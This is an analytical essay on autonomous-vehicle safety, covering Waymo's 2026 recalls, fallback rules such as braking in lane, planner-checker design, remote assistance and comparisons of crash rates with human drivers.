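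In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car sends one request for help an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight assistants can keep up. If a power cut raises that to 20 requests an hour per car, the company needs 167 assistants. A safeguard that works for one car can therefore fail when the same event leaves the whole fleet needing help. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, but only another large power cut would properly test that change.

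### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car and drove in anyway. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Nobody was hurt.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane that could be impassable. The cars detected the hazard but did not respond adequately. Waymo does not explain why it designed them this way. Stopping on a fast road has its own risks, but a car that only slows down can still drive into water too deep to cross.

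The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. CBS News reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets. Either the restrictions did not cover those streets or they failed to keep the cars out, and the software still had no adequate response to the water.

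### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in several cities in November 2025. Over the following year its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes, and the company twice restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed. The first half of this history comes from the two versions of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which cites the later recall documents.

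| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June |
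| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a recall on 19 November |

The 13 incidents in April and May led Waymo to recall 3,871 vehicles in June. Waymo said the software may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

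One of these causes is a conflict between requirements, and the other is a misperception. Waymo does not specify the other hazards. If the software ranked avoiding them strictly above staying out of closed lanes, even a slight risk from a nearby vehicle could have led it to drive between the cones. In the CBS News article *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger says that his car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. His account is at least consistent with misjudged priorities.

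The June update addressed both causes. It improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also tried to identify planned closures in advance and allowed remote assistants to do more. The Phoenix zones had all been planned, so in principle the company could have marked them on the cars' maps before any car arrived. When a closure is unannounced, the car has to recognise the cones by itself.

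The incidents resumed in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked that too. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement may not have applied to a traffic break.

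California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, Kelety (2026) reports for the Associated Press. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The DMV stressed that the new incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections.

Waymo said that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and called the circumstances behind the new recall unusual. Both statements may be accurate. Waymo serves over half a million trips a week, so 11 incidents in six weeks are rare per trip. But a car entering a closed lane every few days is a recurring danger to people working in those lanes.

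Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each, apparently the entire driverless fleet. A report listed by The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, gives 3,871, which is the figure from the June filing and was probably carried over. The closed-lane recall had no permanent remedy at the end of November. The repeated returns to freeways suggest that Waymo's tests before each return did not include enough of the layouts the cars later met, but the public documents do not show whether the autumn incidents had the same causes as those in spring.

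### Instructions from police and firefighters

The other November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's signals until something blocked its view of him, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The only detailed account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies. On 8 May 2026 the car stopped when the officer signalled. Cross traffic then hid him, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

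The car had recognised the officer's gesture and responded correctly. What it apparently lacked was a rule that the instruction stays in force when the officer is out of sight. Temporal logic can express such a rule with the operator *U*, meaning "until":

$$G\big(\text{signal to stop}\;\Rightarrow\;(\text{stationary}\;U\;\text{signal to go})\big)$$

Taken literally, the formula would keep the car at the junction after the officer had left, so it also needs a condition for when an instruction lapses. Human drivers apply that condition without thinking. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, and there has been little time since to see whether the change works.

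Some instructions are much harder to anticipate. During a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in August 2025, the California Highway Patrol told drivers to reverse along the freeway. A Waymo car could not, and an officer spent about half an hour moving it, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by The Machine Herald (2026). After a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, a Waymo car blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes while a remote worker asked an officer for identification. That account comes from the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database, so its details need confirmation. Checking who is giving orders protects a car from impostors, but in this case it delayed the crews.

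### Other operators

In August 2025 a car run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board, who was not injured. Press reports did not establish whether the car failed to detect the barriers, misread them or planned a path past them. Engineers elsewhere would need to know which it was to avoid the same mistake.

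In the United States, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they sometimes crossed the centre line near junctions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin. There are too few cases, with too little detail about each, to compare companies, and Waymo's list of incidents is long partly because its cars drive so much.

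### Which of these situations could designers have foreseen?

Designers could have foreseen almost all of these situations. School buses stop every weekday, road crews close lanes every night, and learner drivers study what to do at a dark traffic light. Even the sudden flood resembles Koopman and Widen's example of an event that designers can plan for years ahead. The order to reverse along a freeway is the best candidate for a situation nobody had considered, and in that case the car got stuck. The more dangerous behaviour occurred in ordinary situations that the software already had some rule for.

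Ordinary kinds of situations can still be unfamiliar in their details, which explains some failures of recognition. No two construction zones have quite the same cones, signs and lighting, so each can be unfamiliar to a car, much as the altered scenes used by Gerstenecker and colleagues were to the models they tested. But unfamiliar details do not explain why a car that had stopped for a bus drove on, or why one that had detected deep water entered it. In those cases, testing how the existing rules interacted and whether each response was strong enough would have helped more than a longer list of situations.

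A collision in Santa Monica raises the question of how cautious a car should be before anything goes wrong. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing between junctions in a school zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo reported minor injuries and said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle. It said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimated using its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

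NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison leaves this question open because it starts both drivers at the same speed, and a driver who expected children might already have been going more slowly. The law sets a maximum speed for a school zone, but not how far below it a car should drive when parked vehicles hide the pavement. In RSS, that kind of judgement falls under the duty of care where visibility is limited.

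### How often did the cars get it right?

Incident reports contain almost only failures, so they can't be used alone to calculate a failure rate. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA required Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Suppose the fleet passed 20 buses illegally in ten weeks. If it met 10,000 stopped buses in that time, it failed once in 500 encounters, and if it met 500, it failed once in 25. The first rate might be better than that of human drivers and the second would be alarming, but the list of incidents would be identical. The five other vehicles that passed the bus in Austin show that human drivers are not a demanding standard, although one morning on one street is too little evidence to estimate how often people do this.

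Companies also choose which successes to publicize. KABC's *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows* (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive posted a video in May 2026 of a car steering around a vehicle that had crashed in front of it on a Los Angeles freeway. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark junctions is more informative because it is a total, but outsiders cannot check it or see how many attempts went badly.

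The absence of collisions is limited evidence as well. The school districts in Austin and Atlanta counted 25 incidents in 2025, with no injuries. If each incident had carried the same independent probability *p* of hitting a child, the chance of 25 without a collision would be

$$(1-p)^{25}$$

This is still 5% when *p* is about 11%, so by the usual statistical standard the record cannot rule out a risk that high per incident. The true risk was probably much lower, since the cars could still detect and brake for children, as Waymo points out in its recall report. The incident count adds little support to that argument, which depends on the cars' perception and braking.

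## What should a car do when its specification runs out?

No developer can list every situation in advance, so a car also needs a default action that is acceptable when no rule fits or the software has low confidence. After a minor collision, Cruise's cars defaulted to pulling out of traffic, and at a dark traffic light, Waymo's cars sometimes defaulted to asking a person. Other common defaults are to slow down, to brake without leaving the lane, to avoid moves other drivers would not expect, and to end the trip when conditions fall outside the operational design domain (ODD).

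These defaults are bounded heuristics, simple rules for picking an acceptable action with limited information and time, without calculating the best outcome. The underlying idea comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who argued in the 1950s that people rarely have the information or computing power to find the best option. Instead, they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, which he called satisficing.

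One such rule for a car is to drive only as fast as lets it stop within the stretch of road it can see to be clear. If that stretch is *s* metres long, the response time is *ρ* and the car brakes at *b*, its speed *v* must satisfy

$$v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2b}\leq s$$

With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 7 m/s², a car that sees 20 m of clear road may drive at up to 49 km/h, and one that sees 10 m may drive at up to 32 km/h. The software does not have to estimate what might be standing beyond that stretch or how likely it is. But the speed limit depends on the braking value, and on ice that allows only 1 m/s², it falls to 21 km/h for 20 m of clear road. The rule also does not cover a child who runs into the clear stretch from the side.

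### When a simple rule beats an estimate

A calculation that uses more information ought to do at least as well as a rule that ignores it. With accurate estimates it does, but with poor ones it can do worse. Suppose swerving is better than braking in a share *q* of emergencies, and the software judges correctly which is better with probability *a*. Each justified swerve prevents an amount of harm *G*, and each mistaken one adds an amount *L*. Following the software's judgement then beats always braking only if

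$$a\,q\,G>(1-a)(1-q)\,L$$

If swerving is better than braking in 10 emergencies out of 100, software that chooses correctly 80% of the time makes 8 good swerves and 18 bad ones. When a good swerve prevents as much harm as a bad one causes, the software must be right more than 90% of the time to do less harm than always braking. If a good swerve prevents more than three times as much harm as a bad one causes, being right 75% of the time is enough.

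A more careful planner would allow for its own errors and swerve only on very strong evidence. This adjustment depends on the planner's error rate, which developers measure on test scenes and which may be higher by an unknown amount in an unfamiliar scene. A simple rule is therefore most likely to do better than the planner when the default suits most cases and nobody knows how bad the planner's estimates are, and least likely to when exceptions are common or when following the default in those cases would cause serious harm.

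### Braking in a straight line

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, considers a car that cannot stop in time and will hit something whether it stays in its lane or swerves. She argues that it should always brake in a straight line, partly because of how tyres work. A tyre can exert only a limited force before it slides, and braking and steering both draw on that force. In an idealised model with friction coefficient *μ* and gravity *g*,

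$$a_{brake}^2+a_{steer}^2\leq(\mu g)^2$$

Suppose the grip limit is 8 m/s² and a car travelling at 15 m/s is 12 m from a pedestrian. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at 5.7 m/s. If it uses 4.8 m/s² of its grip to steer, it has 6.4 m/s² left for braking. It then moves about 2.5 m sideways and misses the pedestrian, but it hits anyone standing level with them on the pavement at about 8.4 m/s, with more than twice the energy of the straight-line collision.

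The higher speed matters because a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and over five times the risk at 30 km/h, according to research that Davnall quotes. A swerving car is also more likely to spin and take an impact on its side. Davnall cites figures for crashes at 30 mph in which 3% of drivers died in frontal impacts and 25% died in impacts on the driver's side.

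Her other argument, which resembles Hölzer's case for braking by default, is that a car almost never has enough information about the result of a swerve to justify one. For example, the people at the front of a group hide those behind them, and a grass verge may conceal a ditch.

The argument is convincing for towns and for emergencies in which every path is blocked. She also claims that any swerve sharp enough to avoid something within stopping distance is wildly risky. That is doubtful at motorway speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to steer around an object grows only in proportion to speed. At 30 m/s, the same car needs 56 m to stop. If it brakes in lane for an obstacle 40 m ahead, it will hit the obstacle at about 16 m/s. Moving 2 m sideways in the 1.3 seconds available uses less than a third of the car's grip, and the car will be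 about one lane over once it has straightened up. Steering is therefore the better choice if the next lane is empty.

Davnall limits her firm conclusion to emergencies with a single vehicle. In one of her harder cases, a tarpaulin blows in front of a car with a lorry close behind it, and an emergency stop could do more harm than hitting the tarpaulin. She still thinks stopping is worth considering as a general policy, since the alternative is to let software judge which objects are safe to hit.

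### What people prefer when risks are uncertain

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the public would accept such a default. Its two online experiments, with 1,638 participants in total, gave people probabilities instead of the certain deaths used in the Moral Machine. A Society for Risk Analysis press release, *To crash or swerve?* (2018), describes the design.

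In the first experiment, 872 people read about a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of a car. If the car stays in its lane and brakes, it has a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian. If it swerves, its chance of hitting a bystander on the pavement is either 50% or unknown. When the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's 50%, nobody chose to swerve. When both were 50%, the expected harm was the same either way, but people still found staying in the lane more acceptable. When the bystander's risk was unknown, about 70% preferred to stay. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, adds that in this condition people wanted an automated car to stay even when the pedestrian's risk was 80%, though they did not apply the same rule to a human driver.

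Meder and colleagues report that the preference for staying in the lane varied considerably with the stated probabilities, but less when the bystander's risk was unknown. The transport site Mobility Lab overstated the finding when it summarised the answer as staying in the lane "even if more people will die", because each path endangered one person.

In the second experiment, 766 people judged a car after learning what had happened. If the car had stayed in its lane, the outcome didn't affect how they thought it should drive. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when it had hit nobody, but fewer than 20% did when it had hit someone. After a crash, a company could therefore defend the default of staying in the lane more easily than swerving, whether or not staying had reduced harm.

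The scenario doesn't show why people had this preference. Swerving took the car onto the pavement, towards someone who had no part in the danger, so people may have wanted to protect that bystander rather than have the car follow its default. A version in which the car swerves into another traffic lane would help to separate these two motives. Kahl connects the preference with rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it follows a rule with the best results across a class of cases. On that view, braking in lane could be right even where a swerve would do less harm, because people can learn to expect it, though neither experiment measured whether they do.

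### Rules that road users could accept

Héder doubts that designers can choose the outcomes of crashes, and he bases a proposal on this kind of predictability. He takes a contractarian view, in which moral norms are compromises between people pursuing their own interests. He concludes that carmakers should propose rules and ask for consent rather than search for moral truths. His example of such a rule is that an automated car brakes hard in an emergency and never swerves.

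Héder thinks agreement is easier here than on most social questions because the same person may be a pedestrian in the morning, a cyclist at midday and a passenger in the evening. Malicious people could also exploit a car that swerves to save the larger group by stepping into the road to send it towards somebody else. Héder admits that never swerving would cause some deaths that a human driver might have prevented, but he expects fewer such situations over time as people adapt to cars whose behaviour they know.

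For this to work, companies would have to publicise the rule and apply it without exception. Héder compares it to a red light, where drivers stop even when no other car is in sight. But drivers do pass a red light when a police officer waves them through, so even that rule has exceptions. People also don't all switch equally between being passengers and pedestrians. A child or someone who never rides in a car bears the rule's risks mainly as a pedestrian, and a majority of passengers could agree to a compromise that favours passengers.

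### Emergency behaviour from duties of care

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, look for the contract in existing American law. One of them, the engineer Chris Gerdes, argues in a talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, that society has already settled how safe is safe enough through the duty of care it places on drivers. The group's principles are, in order:

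- The car must keep its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break a traffic rule if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful action would work, obeying would cause greater harm, and nobody else's duty of care is breached.
- Otherwise it obeys explicit traffic rules. Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose the interpretation that keeps traffic moving if the risk is reasonable.

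The second principle follows the necessity defence, under which a court can excuse someone who broke a law to prevent a greater harm. To apply the principles, a planner uses three nested zones around the car. If another road user enters the outermost zone, the ride may become uncomfortable. The middle zone marks the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care. If an object is predicted to enter the innermost zone, a collision is imminent. The middle zone is usually smaller than the distance RSS requires, because a zone that is too cautious could rule out evasive moves the car needs.

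If a pedestrian steps out and the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid them. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can. It never causes a second collision to avoid the first. The table compares this policy with never swerving, and with a planner that minimises expected harm and has accurate estimates.

| The car cannot stop in time, and | Minimise expected harm | Never swerve | Exceptional driving principles |
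|---|---|---|---|
| the oncoming lane is empty | Cross the line | Brake in lane | Cross the line |
| five people are ahead and one cyclist is alongside | Swerve towards the cyclist | Brake in lane | Brake in lane |
| one person is ahead and an empty parked car is alongside | Scrape the parked car | Brake in lane | Brake in lane, read literally |

The last row is a weakness. D'Amato and colleagues treat any collision as harm regardless of severity, and their planning requirements protect objects as well as people. Taken literally, these requirements would have the car hit a pedestrian to spare an empty vehicle, which German law would not allow. Protecting only people, or only occupied vehicles, would fix this.

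Their legal research also counts against the simpler rules. Under California's jury instructions, ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking when that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision, so a car that never swerves could fall short of what the law expects of a person. Davnall assumes that a driver who hits a braking car from behind is at fault, but Florida courts presume this only until the driver shows, for example, that the car in front stopped unexpectedly.

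### A planner, a checker and a fallback

Engineers usually put a default into practice by running a simple program alongside a complex one. It works in these steps:

1. The main planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path for the next several seconds.
2. A much simpler checker tests the path against a few conditions, for example that the car can stop within the road it has confirmed to be clear, that the sensor data are recent and that the car is still inside its ODD.
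3. If the path passes, the car follows it. If it fails, or the planner sends nothing in time, a switch hands control to the fallback.
4. The fallback brings the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable state, usually stopped, that it seeks when it cannot continue.
5. The car stays there until a separate condition allows it to resume, so that it does not alternate between the two programs.

The car has to switch to its fallback while the fallback can still work. A car travelling at 25 m/s needs about 86 m to stop if switching takes 0.3 s and the fallback brakes at 4 m/s². If the checker accepts paths with only 60 m of clear road, the fallback will sometimes start too late, however reliably it brakes.

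With this arrangement, engineers can thoroughly examine the checker, which is a small program, even if they cannot do the same for the planner. But the checker helps less if it tends to fail when the planner does. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses 1 in 100 of those paths. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million hours. If a tenth of the planner's errors come from perception software that the checker also uses, and the checker misses all of those and 1 in 100 of the rest, a dangerous path gets through about once every 92,000 hours.

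A fault can also remove information that the fallback needs. D'Amato and colleagues propose that a car that loses its view of its surroundings should keep following, as far as possible, the requirements that applied just before the failure. If it was about to hit someone, it would have to assume that the person is still there. Uber's software in Tempe did nearly the opposite when it discarded the woman's tracking history.

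### What remote assistance adds

A person assisting remotely can recognise things that the software cannot, such as a film set or a street party, and can tell a stopped car when it may set off again, which simple fallbacks decide badly. But remote assistance is too slow for emergencies. At 25 m/s, a car covers 750 m in the 30 seconds an answer might take, so it must already be safe while it waits. The answer may also be wrong, as it was in the Austin school bus case.

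Delays grow long before a team reaches its capacity. Suppose one assistant needs 30 seconds per request on average and can therefore handle 120 an hour. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and variable handling times, the average time from request to answer is

$$W=\frac{1}{120-\lambda}\text{ hours}$$

where *λ* is the number of requests per hour. At 60 requests it is one minute, at 108 it is five minutes and at 114 it is ten. Pooling many assistants shortens the waits, but a cautious software update that makes every car ask slightly more often can still push a busy team into long delays.

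### "If uncertain, stop" in three places

The rule works well on an empty side street. A car at 30 km/h that brakes gently at 3 m/s² stops in under three seconds and about 12 m. Anyone behind has time to see it and can probably drive round it. The main drawback is delay, though a stopped car can also block an ambulance.

A car that stops in a live freeway lane shifts the danger to the people behind it. Suppose it stays there for five minutes and a vehicle approaches in that lane every three seconds. If no queue forms to protect it, 100 drivers in turn must notice and avoid it. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of a crash is about 1%. Driving slowly to the shoulder or the next exit would usually be safer, provided the car can still detect its surroundings well enough to get there. But the Waymo car at the flooded road in San Antonio also slowed down and continued, when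 it should have stopped.

At a level crossing, the right action depends on a few metres. Suppose the rails and their safety margin extend 12 m past the stop line, and a car travelling at 13 m/s becomes uncertain 10 m before the line. Ignoring response time, braking at 4 m/s² would stop it 11 m past the line, where a train could hit it, while full braking at 8 m/s² would stop it almost exactly at the line. A car already on the rails should get off them, even if it cannot tell what lies ahead, because a train may need a kilometre to stop. No car should enter the crossing unless there is room for it on the far side.

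The rule therefore has to become "stop where stopping is safe". This rule is also a specification that holds only under certain conditions. It assumes that the car can stop before it reaches the hazard, that others can see and avoid it, and that the stopping place is not dangerous. To apply it, the car must know where it is relative to rails, tunnels and junctions, but it may be uncertain because it has lost track of its position.

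### When every car has the same default

Stopping can cause trouble when a whole fleet does it at once, as asking for help did during the San Francisco power cut. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping during any hour. If the cars stop independently, an average of one stops per hour, and ten or more stop in about one hour in nine million. If they share a trigger, such as fog or a faulty map update, all 1,000 may stop together once in 1,000 hours. The average is the same in both cases, but 1,000 cars stopping together could block ambulance routes across a city.

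Companies could reduce this danger by giving cars different defaults or sending some to nearby parking places before they stop. But varied defaults are harder for other road users to learn, and Héder's proposal depends on every car behaving the same way. A better compromise may be to keep emergency braking uniform and vary only where cars go to wait, since nobody has to predict that in a split second.

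### Heuristics or richer reasoning?

Defenders of simple rules can accept that every fallback makes assumptions. They reply that a simple rule makes few, so engineers can list them, test each one and explain the rule to the public. An inspector can check whether a car brakes in its lane far more easily than whether it has weighed five people's risks correctly. This is a good reason to prefer a simple rule when it does about as well as a method that weighs risks.

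Predictability is a weaker reason than it seems, though, because others can tell what a car will do only once it starts braking in its lane. The start of braking depends on perception software that may react to a shadow or miss a person, and no one outside the car can predict that.

Evidence could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could run the same emergencies twice, once with the default and once with the richer planner, and count all the resulting injuries, including those of drivers who run into a stopped car. The scenes would have to include kinds that the planner's developers had not seen. The test would show how often leaving the lane is better and how often the planner recognises this, the two quantities *q* and *a* in the earlier inequality. It would need many scenes, because a planner that judges 95 of 100 correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 89% to 98%,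 which does not establish that it exceeds a threshold of 90%. With 950 correct out of 1,000, the range is about 93% to 96%. Researchers would also have to measure how human drivers respond to a car that stops without an obvious reason.

Until such results exist, the time available is a reasonable guide to choosing a method. A car with one second to act has little use for a calculation it cannot check, but one that has already stopped in a safe place can wait half a minute for a language model's description of the scene or a remote assistant's advice.

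## What can average crash rates establish, and what do they leave out?

A company can avoid the argument over rules and defaults by comparing its cars' crash rate per mile with that of human drivers. The result is an average-case safety claim, and robotaxis have now driven enough miles to support some such claims.

### How many miles does a claim need?

Suppose a fleet has a constant rate of *λ* deaths per mile, and one death does not make another more likely. The chance of driving *m* miles without a death is then $e^{-\lambda m}$. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below *λ*, a fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate *λ* would have had at most a 5% chance of doing the same:

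$$e^{-\lambda m}\leq 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m\geq\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, a figure that *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made well known. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

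A fleet that passes this test has shown only that it is no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving, because a small difference in rates is easily lost in random variation. If the fleet's true rate is a fraction *δ* below the human rate, the usual approximation for the miles needed is

$$m\approx\frac{1.645^2\,(1-\delta)}{\delta^2\,\lambda}$$

Showing a 20% improvement takes about 5 billion miles of driving, and showing a 5% improvement takes about 94 billion. Even after driving that far, the fleet has only a 50% chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate a car's safety before release through test driving alone.

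Comparing crash rates takes fewer miles of driving when the events are frequent. If human drivers have four police-reported crashes per million miles, 750,000 miles without one would be enough. Large differences also take fewer miles to detect than small ones, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) points out. For both reasons, companies can support claims about injuries long before claims about deaths. But the calculation holds only if the cars face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers, as Thomas (2016) noted in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, during a mailing-list discussion of the figures among engineers.

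### Waymo's record

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Press reports of November 2026 repeat the claim, including Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). The figures come from Waymo's Safety Impact page, which compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo announced them in late September, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June.

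| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. If chance is the only source of error, a count of three is compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. That range is wide but well above zero, and it does not account for errors in the benchmark.

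The reduction varies considerably with the type of crash. The table gives the main types of injury crash.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
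| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. Head-on crashes are an exception to the general pattern, because Waymo had 9 that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

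The latest peer-reviewed version of Waymo's analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, it found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at junctions. These results are close to the current figures on the website, which applies the same methods to more miles.

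Nobody can yet claim that Waymo's cars reduce deaths by any particular amount. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over 271.3 million miles, so even zero deaths would fall just short of the 95% confidence standard. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. It includes them in the serious-injury category, but a 95% reduction in that category could hide a much smaller reduction in deaths.

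Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it took the place of the other driver. Because the simulations only cover crashes that people caused, they can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only an automated car would cause.

### Insurance claims and independent studies

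Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on anyone calling the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared third-party liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same areas. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had no injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the follow-up, which covered 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of other people's cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

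The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis. Teoh and his co-authors took the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and incidents with the automation switched off. They then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that test, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. The Waymo cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

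Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% from chance alone. This figure depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to discard, but even if they had wrongly discarded one for every two they kept, Waymo's rate would still be 53% lower. The human count also includes only reported crashes, and people fail to report about half, which makes Waymo look worse in the comparison.

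The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they use different outcomes, years and methods. Waymo's injury rate differs little between San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), while the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The size of the reduction in a city therefore depends more on the benchmark than on how the cars performed there.

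One company's average crash rate does not apply to another company. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human drivers who worked for ride-hailing services, a better match than the general public. Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate and Cruise's was significantly above it, although each company had driven only about a million miles or less. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate for most other companies, because American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven.

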